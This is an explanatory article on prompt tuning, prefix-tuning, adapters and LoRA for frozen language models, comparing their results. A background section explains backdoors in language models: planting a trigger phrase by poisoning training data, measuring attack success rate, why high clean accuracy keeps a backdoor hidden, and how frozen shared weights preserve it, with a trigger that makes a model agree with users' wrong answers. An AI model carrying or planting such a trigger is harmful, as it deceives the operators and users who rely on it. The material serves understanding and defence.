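# Prompt tuning of frozen language models, and the security of the shared base model

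## Background: how language models are adapted, and what a backdoor is

Prompt tuning adapts a large language model to a particular task by training a short series of vectors that go in front of the user's text, while the model's own weights stay unchanged. One copy of the model can therefore serve many tasks, each with its own small file of vectors. Sharing the model also creates a security risk, because any fault in it, including behaviour that someone deliberately planted, can affect all of those tasks.

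### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mainly uses a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon). The model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's *embedding*, in a table. Everything after that lookup is arithmetic on vectors, so a learned vector can serve as input even if it corresponds to no word.

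The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design that large language models still use. Its basic layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

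The model's *weights* are the numbers in the embedding table and the matrices of the layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training computes a gradient (how the error on some examples would change with each weight) and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Each layer runs several attention *heads* in parallel. A single head has three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and multiplies each incoming vector $x$ by all three to get a *query* $xW_Q$, a *key* $xW_K$ and a *value* $xW_V$. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

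$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In words: the output for a token is a weighted average of the tokens' values, with most of the weight on tokens whose keys have a large dot product with that token's query. The softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost disappear.

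For example, if a token's query gives scores of 2 and 0 for two positions, the softmax weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third position with a score of 2 changes the weights to roughly 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, for the three positions in order. This changes the output a good deal without changing any of the model's matrices.

### Full fine-tuning, and a copy for every task

Pre-training on a large body of general text produces a *base model*. For several years the usual way to turn a base model into, say, a summariser was *full fine-tuning*, in which training continues on examples of the task and may change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, describe it as a move from the pre-trained weights $\Phi_0$ to new weights $\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi$ in pursuit of

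$$\max_{\Phi}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_{\Phi}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of task examples, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the desired output, which the model should predict token by token. The problem is that $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as $\Phi_0$, so every task requires its own full-sized model. By the same paper's figures, one stored copy of GPT-3 takes 350 gigabytes, and a hundred fine-tuned versions would take about 35 terabytes.

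The copies are also awkward to run, because a server has to process requests for each task's model in a separate batch, as Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) point out in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Down to Scale Up* that training in practice requires 12 to 20 times as much memory as the weights take up, because the training algorithm keeps, among other things, a gradient and two running statistics for each weight it may change.

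*Freezing* a model means keeping its weights fixed during training. Gradients can still pass backwards through the frozen layers to reach trainable parameters.

### Hard prompts, and a search for better ones

One can adapt a frozen model to a new task by writing the task into its input. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a social media post, "I missed the bus today." To find its emotion, one appends "I felt so" and has the model predict the next word. To classify a film review, one can append a sentence with a gap, compare the probabilities of candidate words such as "excellent" and "bad", and map the most probable word to a label. Added text of this kind is called a *hard prompt* because it consists of ordinary tokens.

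Hard prompts take up part of the model's limited input length, leaving less room for the material itself, and a long prompt adds computation to every request. Results also depend on the wording, and Liu and colleagues note that even experienced designers can miss the best one. In 2021, prompting also performed much worse than fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues cite scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, of 71.8 for GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt and 89.3 for a fully fine-tuned T5-XXL, a Google model with about one sixteenth of the parameters. Researchers looked for alternatives because of this gap, but models have since become much better at following prompts, so these scores are a poor guide to how well prompting works now.

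One alternative kept the words and automated the search. The algorithm that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) describe in *AutoPrompt* adds a few placeholder tokens to every input and improves them step by step. For a given placeholder it computes the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the embedding in that position. It then scores every word $w$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ by the dot product of that gradient with the word's embedding $w_{\text{in}}$, and keeps the $k$ best:

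$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}}=\underset{w\in\mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\left[\,w_{\text{in}}^{\top}\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_{\text{prompt}})\right]$$

The dot product only estimates how much a swap would help, so the algorithm runs the model on each of the $k$ candidates and retains whichever does best. On a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, reached 85.2% accuracy with a hand-written prompt, 91.4% with a prompt from the search and 96.7% after full fine-tuning. (The hand-written figure comes from a single template, fixed in advance, and a more patient human might have beaten it.)

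The best prompt put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. Shin and colleagues say they could not have written it by intuition. They call such words "trigger tokens", a confusing term because the words have nothing to do with backdoor triggers.

If the best prompt is gibberish anyway, there seems to be little reason to build it from words. The gradient gives a direction in a continuous space, but a search over tokens has to pick an existing one that lies roughly in that direction. Prompt tuning removes this restriction and learns the prompt's vectors directly.

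### Adapters and LoRA

*Parameter-efficient adaptation* means training a small set of parameters while the base model's weights stay fixed. Lialin and colleagues use a broader definition that includes methods that retrain a few of the existing weights, such as the bias terms. A team that retrains existing weights no longer runs the same base model as other teams, which matters a lot for security even when the change is tiny.

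Adapters are small extra networks inside a frozen model. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) puts two in each layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. An adapter reduces a vector of length $d$ to a much shorter length $m$, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to length $d$ and adds it to the original vector. Each adapter has $2md+d+m$ parameters. Its weights start near zero, so it initially passes its input through almost unchanged, and training begins from the base model's behaviour. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, adapters averaged 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with new parameters equal to 3.6% of the model for each task. The gap was larger on a collection of spam text messages, where adapters scored 95.1% and full fine-tuning 99.3%. Hu and colleagues found that adapters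 increased GPT-2 medium's latency by 21 to 30% on short single requests, but by only 2 to 3% on large batches of longer text.

LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Where the frozen model would compute $W_0x$, the adapted one computes

$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

with $W_0$ of size $d\times k$, $B$ of size $d\times r$ and $A$ of size $r\times k$. Only $A$ and $B$ receive training. The rank $r$ is very small, and that is where the saving comes from: a square matrix of width 12,288, the width in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, whereas $A$ and $B$ together have 98,304 at rank 4. $B$ starts at zero, so again nothing changes until training begins. A task then takes about 35 megabytes, and a hundred tasks plus the shared GPT-3 fit into roughly 354 gigabytes. An operator can also add the product $BA$ into $W_0$ before deployment, which removes any delay,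 and subtract it later to get the original matrix back.

### Backdoors, by way of a spam filter

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort incoming mail into spam and legitimate messages. Whoever trained the filter also secretly taught it to let through any message that contains the phrase "the heron lands at noon". This is a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*, in this case the heron phrase. The backdoor is in the model's weights rather than in any line of code, and it is mixed in with everything else the filter has learned.

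An attacker can plant the backdoor by *poisoning* the training data, here by inserting the phrase into some spam messages and labelling them legitimate. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) assumes a stronger attacker, who controls the whole training process and could even set the weights by hand. Its best-known example is a street-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a particular sticker is on it. The paper distinguishes backdoors, which an attacker creates deliberately and knows how to trigger, from adversarial examples, which exploit mistakes in an honestly trained model.

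Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the system handles correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives the second one formally as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(F')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(F'(\tau(x))=y^{\text{atk}}(x)\right)\right]$$

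where $F'$ is the backdoored model, $\tau(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger inserted, $y^{\text{atk}}(x)$ is the output that the attacker is after, and the average runs over the test inputs $\mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ counts one for a hit and zero for a miss.

Suppose the filter sorts 980 of 1,000 ordinary messages correctly. Its clean accuracy is 98%. If it also lets through 485 of 500 spam messages that contain the phrase, the attack success rate is 97%. The second test uses only spam because a legitimate message would have passed without the phrase. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) likewise restricts the measure to test samples whose true label differs from the attacker's target. If a filter without the backdoor lets through 10 of the same 500 messages, the baseline for the 97% is 2%.

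For models that write free text, deciding whether an output is "what the attacker wants" takes more interpretation, so two papers can both report 95% success while measuring quite different things. When the attack aims at harmful requests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any answer other than a refusal as a success. Khilar used "Quartz ledger:" as a trigger that makes a model agree with a user's wrong guess, for instance about the capital of Peru, and counted the agreements.

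High clean accuracy keeps a backdoor hidden. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer tests the model on private data and accepts it if the accuracy is good enough, which a competent attacker ensures. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion four-token phrases.

The company might still lose the backdoor by luck if it retrains all of the filter's weights to sort job applications. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network that learns one task and then another tends to lose the first abruptly, because the second round of training changes weights the first task depended on. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed pattern, then another,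 and so on. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier patterns decayed. A replication under the same title (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) also found forgetting under ordinary training.

Engineers normally regard forgetting as a nuisance, and freezing the shared weights is one way to prevent it. Houlsby and colleagues credit their adapters with "perfect memory of previous tasks" for this reason. But freezing also protects the weights that hold the rule about the heron from being overwritten.

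Suppose the company's supplier builds the spam filter, a complaints sorter and a summariser on one frozen base model, each with its own small set of learned parameters, and a few hundred other firms build on the same model. What are the consequences of running so many systems on one set of weights that none of them changes?

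## Prompt tuning: learned vectors added to the input

Suppose the supplier wants to build the spam filter on its frozen base model. With prompt tuning, it collects labelled messages and uses gradient descent to find vectors that go in front of every message, where it could otherwise have put a written instruction. Lester and colleagues, who introduced the method, worked with T5 models, which treat every task as text generation. For a spam filter, the model would read the message and then write the word "spam" or "legitimate".

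### One training step

T5-XXL, the largest T5, represents each token as an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so a 60-token message becomes a matrix $X$ with 60 rows and 4,096 columns. The soft prompt is another matrix, $P$, also with 4,096 columns and with as many rows as the designer chooses, say 20. Stacking $P$ on top of $X$ gives $[P;X]$, which has 80 rows and enters the first layer as though the message were 20 tokens longer.

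The rows of a hard prompt would have to come from the embedding table, which is part of the frozen weights $\theta$. Prompt tuning gives $P$ parameters of its own, $\theta_P$, and the model's probability for an answer $Y$ becomes

$$\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y\mid[P;X])$$

Training minimises the negative log-probability of the correct answer, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_P)=-\sum_{t}\log\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(y_t\mid[P;X],\,y_{<t})$$

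This is the objective of full fine-tuning with the sign reversed, except that only $P$ can move. To find out which way it should move, write $H_0=[P;X]$ for the input to the stack of layers and $H_\ell$ for the output of layer $\ell$. (This ignores the fact that T5 has one stack for reading and another for writing.) The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial H_0}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial H_L}\cdot\frac{\partial H_L}{\partial H_{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial H_1}{\partial H_0}$$

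The first 20 rows of the result are the gradient for $P$. The training algorithm uses them to adjust $P$ and ignores the other 60 rows. It then repeats this for the next messages, which each have their own $X$ but share $P$. Training never changes $\theta$.

Training so few numbers still takes a full backward pass because the product above has a factor for every layer. If the trainable numbers were in the last layer, the calculation could stop there. But the prompt is at the input, so the error signal has to pass back through all the frozen layers to reach it.

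Freezing the model mostly saves memory. Lialin and colleagues found that prompt tuning a T5 model with 3 billion parameters needed 8.9 gigabytes, compared with 32.9 for full fine-tuning, but processed the training text no faster. Lester and colleagues trained prompts for T5-XXL on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, using 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips. A 100-vector prompt took nearly four hours on average to come within 1% of its eventual score, while a single-vector prompt took 21 minutes.

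### How few numbers there are

The number of parameters in a soft prompt is its length times the embedding width. T5-XXL has an embedding width of 4,096, so a prompt of 5 vectors has $5\times4{,}096=20{,}480$ parameters and a prompt of 100 vectors has 409,600. The model has about 11.1 billion parameters, so the longer prompt adds roughly 0.004%. For prompts of 100 vectors, the five sizes of T5 compare as follows.

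| T5 size | Weights | Embedding width | Parameters in the prompt | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 512 | 51,200 | 0.066% |
| Base | 248 million | 768 | 76,800 | 0.031% |
| Large | 783 million | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.013% |
| XL | 2.8 billion | 2,048 | 204,800 | 0.007% |
| XXL | 11.1 billion | 4,096 | 409,600 | 0.004% |

The share falls because the number of weights in a model grows much faster than its width. From Small to XXL, the model grows about 145-fold and the prompt only eightfold.

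### The SuperGLUE experiment

Lester and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks at each of the five model sizes, using only that task's data. They trained each 100-vector prompt for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, and repeated everything three times. For comparison, they fully fine-tuned T5 both on each task separately and on all the tasks together. Fine-tuning on all the tasks together produced the stronger baseline.

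Small models did clearly worse with a prompt than with full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at XXL size prompt tuning matched even the stronger baseline. The usual summary, that the gap closes at about 10 billion parameters, is imprecise because the experiment included no model between XL (2.8 billion) and XXL (11.1 billion). The experiment also used the same development set to choose when to stop training and to report scores, which tends to inflate the scores slightly. The two methods had similar numbers of trials to find good settings, with 40 for prompt tuning and 37 for per-task fine-tuning.

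Prompt tuning has a clearer advantage over hard prompts. Prompt-tuned T5-Large beat the score of 71.8 that GPT-3 had reached with a hard prompt, although GPT-3 has more than 220 times as many parameters. Prompt-tuned T5-Small matched a version of GPT-3 more than 16 times its size.

This comparison is hardly fair, because GPT-3 had only a handful of examples, while the soft prompts were trained on whole training sets, about 100,000 examples for one of the tasks. But the method is meant to use that much labelled data without changing the model, and that much data wouldn't fit in a hard prompt. The team also tried GPT-3's hand-written prompts on T5, which scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. So T5 followed hard prompts poorly, even though the XXL model did as well with soft prompts as with full fine-tuning.

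### Length, starting point and pre-training

The team then varied one choice at a time, leaving the others at their defaults.

Lester and colleagues first varied the prompt length, testing 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models did badly with one vector and much better with 20. Beyond 20 the gains were marginal, and past 100 the larger models seemed to get slightly worse. T5-XXL, however, gave strong results with just one vector. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce a given behaviour.

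XXL's advantage over Small can't come from the number of trained parameters. XXL performs much better with a one-vector prompt, which has 4,096 parameters, than Small does with a 100-vector prompt, which has 51,200. What the frozen model can already do must matter more.

The team tried three ways of setting the prompt's starting values for gradient descent: random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, embeddings of words drawn from the 5,000 most common in the vocabulary, and embeddings of the task's answer words. For a spam filter, the last option would mean starting one vector at the embedding for "spam", another at the embedding for "legitimate", and the rest at embeddings of common words. Starting from the answer words worked best and random numbers worked worst, with large differences on small models and negligible ones at XXL size.

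The third choice concerns the frozen model itself. T5 was pre-trained to fill gaps in text. For example, it might receive the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" with two gaps, each marked by a special token, and have to produce the missing words with the same special tokens between them. A model with only this training has never been given ordinary text without markers, and every output it was trained to produce began with one. Full fine-tuning easily corrects the tendency to produce markers, but Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt alone would have difficulty doing so, since it can't adjust the weights that produce the output.

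They were right about most sizes. Only two of the five unmodified T5 models worked well, and Small beat Base, Large and XL. On many tasks the three mid-sized models scored zero because they never produced a valid answer word. They either copied part of the input or wrote nothing. The three repeat runs gave similar results, so this wasn't due to chance. Adding a marker to the start of every correct answer, to make it look more like the pre-training data, hardly helped.

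The remedy was to continue T5's pre-training on ordinary text, with the task of continuing a passage from its beginning. This changes the weights, but only once, before anyone trains a prompt, and the result is a single frozen model for all later tasks. Longer training generally worked better, up to the 100,000 steps that the team adopted as its default, a tenth of T5's original training. XXL gave strong results even without this extra training and gained only modestly from it.

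It is an open question why XXL's performance depends so little on the prompt's starting values and the model's pre-training. Lester and colleagues report the pattern in both cases but give a reason only for prompt length. A large model may have so many good prompts that gradient descent finds one from almost anywhere, but the experiments don't test this. XXL did well with one vector and sensible starting values, and with 100 vectors and random ones, but the experiments didn't combine a single vector, random starting values and an unadapted model.

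### Other domains

If the model's general knowledge of language stays fixed, a prompt should be less likely to memorise quirks of its training data, and so should work better when the inputs change. Lester and colleagues tested this by training on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and scoring the result on question sets from other sources. Scores are in F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps the correct one. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the runs.

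| Test set | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (as in training) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedicine | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
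| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

The result for TextbookQA is striking, but the other five differences average −0.1, which is close to a draw. Lester and colleagues point out that DROP uses Wikipedia, like SQuAD, so there was little change of domain for the prompt to exploit. That doesn't explain why the prompt also did slightly worse on DuoRC, whose texts about films are very different from Wikipedia.

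A second test used two datasets of paired sentences. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to spot duplicates. MRPC contains pairs of sentences from news articles, and the task is to spot paraphrases. A prompt trained on QQP reached 76.3% accuracy on MRPC, against 73.1% for a fully fine-tuned model. When trained on MRPC and tested on QQP, the prompt was half a point better on accuracy and 1.2 points worse on F1, which is about the size of the noise. The two experiments suggest that freezing the model does no harm when the inputs change and sometimes helps a lot, but they are too few to support a stronger claim.

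### Five prompts voting

Engineers often train several models on the same task and take the majority answer, because independently trained models make partly different mistakes. This quickly becomes impractical with full copies of T5-XXL, which take 42 gibibytes each, but prompts need little storage and can share one frozen model. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task on one frozen T5-XXL. To answer a question, they put five copies of the question into one batch, each behind a different prompt, and took the majority answer.

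A single prompt averaged 90.5 over the eight tasks. Picking the best of the five for each task gave 91.0, and the vote gave 91.3. The vote equalled or beat the best single prompt on every task. Voting can cancel out mistakes that come from the training of one particular prompt, but it does not protect against a fault in the base model, which all five prompts share.

### Small models and hard-to-train prompts

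Independent tests soon confirmed that prompt tuning trails full fine-tuning in smaller models but roughly matches it in large ones. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, compared full fine-tuning with prompts at the input layer on several other model families. On BoolQ, the 2-billion-parameter GLM model reached 79.7% with prompt tuning and 88.3% with fine-tuning, while the 10-billion-parameter version reached 88.8% and 88.7%. On CB, a small set of inference problems, the gap shrank from 20 points in the smaller model to half a point in the larger one.

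Prompt tuning did much worse on models with fewer than a billion parameters. RoBERTa-large, the 355-million-parameter model from the AutoPrompt experiments, scored 62.3% on BoolQ with a soft prompt and 86.9% with full fine-tuning. About 62% of BoolQ's development questions have the answer "yes", so the soft prompt did no better than answering "yes" every time.

The same paper found input-only prompts nearly useless for extractive question answering, in which the model marks the stretch of a passage that contains the answer. RoBERTa-large marked exactly the right words in 1.2% of SQuAD questions, against 88.9% after fine-tuning. However, the T5 prompts of Lester and colleagues reached an F1 of 94.8 on SQuAD. T5 writes its answer as text, whereas the models in the later paper had to label every token of the passage. The failure therefore seems to come from the models' small size or the labelling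 format, rather than from the subject matter. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the distance between the input and the prediction, and their remedy is to put learned vectors into every layer, as prefix-tuning does.

Prompt tuning is also weak at generating text from very little data. In *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation*, Hu, Meinel and Yang (2023) had T5-Large turn database entries into sentences and measured their overlap with human-written ones using BLEU. In the smallest setting, with 8 examples per sample, prompt tuning scored 38.1 and fine-tuning scored 43.5. Adding one trainable scaling factor for each prompt vector, which made the input $[s\odot P;X]$, raised prompt tuning's score to 42.0. With 16 examples, the scaled prompt came within 0.3 points of fine-tuning.

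The scaling factors add nothing to what a prompt can express. Multiplying a learned vector by a number gives another vector, which ordinary prompt tuning could also have reached. If the score still rises by four points, then better prompts existed and ordinary prompt tuning wasn't finding them. At least part of the weakness on small models is therefore a training problem, which better training could reduce.

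The results of Lialin and colleagues also suggest a severe training problem. They compared 14 methods on three SuperGLUE tasks and a summarisation task. Prompt tuning averaged about 9 points on T5-Large and 8 on the 3-billion-parameter T5, while full fine-tuning reached 67 and 75. Prompt tuning never beat the strategy of always giving the same answer. A text-writing model can score below this strategy because it may fail to produce a valid answer. On T5-Large, the outcome also depended heavily on the random seed, with a confidence interval of ±31 around a mean of 9.

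These figures flatly contradict those of Lester and colleagues, but the set-ups differed. Lialin and colleagues trained for 3 epochs or at least 100 steps on the SuperGLUE tasks, while Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps. The highest learning rate Lialin and colleagues tried was 0.001, while Lester and colleagues settled on 0.3. Lialin and colleagues' version of the method also trained some 4.4 million parameters on T5-Large, about 43 times as many as a 100-vector prompt has. Their experiment does not test the original claim that prompt tuning catches up at 11 billion parameters, because they give no score for a model of that size. It does show that prompt tuning performs poorly with the same short budget and moderate settings as the other methods, since LoRA matched full fine-tuning under those conditions.

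Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, treat the vectors of a prompt as a cloud of points and add a penalty to the loss when the points bunch together or drift too far apart. They report faster convergence and better final accuracy. They chose this approach because tidier clouds accompany higher accuracy during training, but that correlation alone is weak evidence that tidiness helps, since both could simply improve as training goes on.

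### Does the finding hold for decoder-only models?

Most current language models are *decoder-only*, meaning that a single stack of layers both processes the input and generates the output, and each position can attend only to earlier positions. The part of T5 that processes the input has no such restriction, and neither does GLM as Liu and colleagues used it. In T5, the soft prompt's positions can attend to the user's message, so what the frozen layers compute at those positions depends on the message. In a decoder-only model, the prompt comes before the message and can't attend to it, so the layers compute the same thing at the prompt's positions for every message, and only later positions can adapt to the message. A soft prompt method that works on T5 may therefore not work on a decoder-only model.

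The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, a Google study of decoder-only models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation. They found that larger models substantially narrowed the gap between full fine-tuning and the two parameter-efficient methods they tested, prompt tuning and LoRA. That agrees with the T5 result in direction, although a narrower gap isn't a closed one. They also fitted their results to a formula for the loss,

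$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\frac{A}{Z^{\alpha}\,D^{\beta}}+E$$

in which $D$ is the number of training examples, $Z$ is whatever else they were varying, and $A$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants to be fitted. When $Z$ is the length of the prompt, $\alpha$ comes out well below 0.01. Even at 0.01, doubling the prompt would cut the reducible part of the loss by only 0.7%. Lengthening it from 50 to as many as 600 vectors brought little benefit and made training unstable, and Zhang and colleagues judged LoRA the steadier method. Prompt tuning did have the edge over LoRA when there were only a few thousand examples.

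The formula poorly predicted how prompts and LoRA would perform on English–Chinese translation with the 16-billion-parameter model, which is the largest and so matters most for a claim about size. The team attributes this partly to problems in pre-training that model and partly to having only four smaller sizes to fit the curve to.

*PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, tested seven tuning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a decoder-only model from Meta, using 27 datasets. The soft prompt had 100 vectors, which came to 409,600 parameters, as with T5-XXL, because the two models are equally wide. It averaged 50.0, while LoRA averaged 80.1. The trained prompt beat the untouched model on only 6 of the 27 datasets, and it lowered the simple mean of the scores from about 57 to 50.

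On QQP, which has more than 360,000 training examples, the untouched model scored 0.5, the model with the trained prompt 0.7, and the model with LoRA 88.2. A lack of data can't explain the trained prompt's low score, and training seems to have barely moved the prompt in any useful direction. Belanec and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, for every method and dataset in their benchmark, while Lester and colleagues had searched between 0.001 and 0.5. The models and training algorithms differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a rate twenty times below the bottom of that range is an obvious possible cause of the poor results. Belanec and colleagues say that soft prompts would probably need settings chosen for each dataset. They also didn't fully fine-tune the model, so their results don't measure the gap between prompt tuning and full fine-tuning.

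For decoder-only models, the finding about size has some support but no clean test. A clean test would compare several sizes of one model family and tune the settings of each method with equal care, as Lester and colleagues did for T5. None of the models in these experiments has more than 16 billion parameters, so applying their results to far larger systems is extrapolation. Belanec and colleagues note that people who adapt decoder-only models generally use LoRA or one of its relatives.

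## Prefix-tuning and related methods: learned vectors at every layer

A soft prompt enters a model at the input, so it can influence the upper layers only through the frozen layers below them. Prefix-tuning instead gives every layer its own learned vectors. Li and Liang (2021) introduced it for text generation in *Prefix-Tuning*, and Lester and colleagues later described prompt tuning as a simplification of it.

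### How a prefix works

Prefix-tuning builds on the fact that context changes a language model's output without changing its weights. For example, the word "Barack" makes "Obama" much more likely to come next. In a decoder-only model, earlier text affects later text only through the keys and values computed from it at each layer, which later tokens attend to. Anyone who can set these keys and values directly doesn't need the earlier text. The model behaves as though a few extra tokens were in its context, even if no real tokens could have produced those keys and values.

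Let $h_i$ stand for what the model stores at position $i$, meaning the keys and values of all its layers. Normally it computes $h_i$ from the token $z_i$ and from what it stored at earlier positions. Prefix-tuning adds a set of positions $\mathsf{P}_{\text{idx}}$ at the front and defines

$$h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i\in\mathsf{P}_{\text{idx}}\\[2pt] \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i,\,h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

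where $P_\theta$ is a trainable matrix with one row per prefix position and $\phi$ are the frozen weights. At a prefix position, the model simply copies a row of the matrix. At any other position it computes as usual, but the prefix is always among the earlier positions, so the result depends on $P_\theta$ and gradient descent can improve it. The objective is the same as in full fine-tuning.

In one of Li and Liang's tasks, GPT-2 receives a data table written out as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" and must produce a sentence such as "Starbucks serves coffee." Suppose the prefix has five positions. When an attention head in the tenth layer processes the word "coffee", it compares that token's query with five learned keys and with the keys of the real tokens so far, then averages all the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The eleventh layer does the same with five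 different learned keys and values.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, each with a key and a value of width 1,024 per position. One prefix position therefore takes $24\times2\times1{,}024=49{,}152$ numbers, and five take 245,760. Li and Liang used a prefix of length 5 for E2E, a restaurant dataset, and for WebNLG, which covers topics such as monuments and airports. They round its size to 250K. For DART, a more varied collection of tables, they used length 10, which takes 491,520 numbers, rounded to 500K. These prefixes amount to 0.07% and 0.14% of the model's 345 million weights. A soft prompt of the same length would have 1/48 as many parameters.

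Training $P_\theta$ directly was unstable, and the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values. Li and Liang instead trained a narrower matrix $P'_\theta$, with 512 columns for the table tasks, together with a feed-forward network that expands each row to full width:

$$P_\theta[i,:]=\mathrm{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i,:])$$

After training, they computed $P_\theta$ once, saved it and discarded the rest. The figure commonly given for the share of parameters that prefix-tuning trains, 0.1%, therefore counts only the parameters that are stored. A single matrix that expands 512 numbers to 49,152 has about 25 million entries, a hundred times as many as the finished prefix.

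### Tables, summaries and unfamiliar topics

The table below gives BLEU scores for GPT-2 Medium, with a separate column for the five WebNLG test categories that do not appear in the training data.

| Method | E2E | WebNLG, seen topics | WebNLG, unseen topics | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 68.2 | 64.2 | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuning the top two layers | 68.1 | 53.6 | 18.9 | 41.0 |
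| Adapters, 3% of parameters | 68.9 | 60.4 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Adapters, 0.1% | 66.3 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 42.4 |
| Prefix-tuning, 0.1% | 69.7 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

On familiar topics, the prefix roughly matched full fine-tuning and clearly beat adapters of the same size. On unseen topics, it beat full fine-tuning by almost 18 points, but the larger adapters did better still, so the gain probably came from keeping the model frozen rather than from the prefixes. Retraining only the top two layers gave the worst result. Much of the 18-point gap also came from a weak baseline. With GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning scored 43.1 on the unseen topics and prefix-tuning scored 47.7, a gap of less than five points.

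Neither prefix-tuning nor fine-tuning was reliable on unseen topics. Li and Liang noticed that prefix-tuned models tended to leave facts out, while fine-tuned models tended to get them wrong. Both could also get the same input wrong. Given a cruise ship owned by Costa Crociere, a company based in Genoa, the prefix-tuned model wrote that the ship was "owned by the Costa Rican tourist resort of Genoa", and the fine-tuned model named the Costa Rican government as the owner.

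Li and Liang tested prefix-tuning on training sets of 50 to 500 examples, training ten models at each size. It beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. With so little data, starting the prefix from random numbers gave poor and erratic results, while starting from the model's activations for real words worked much better. The word "summarization" was a slightly better start than "elephant", and both beat random numbers.

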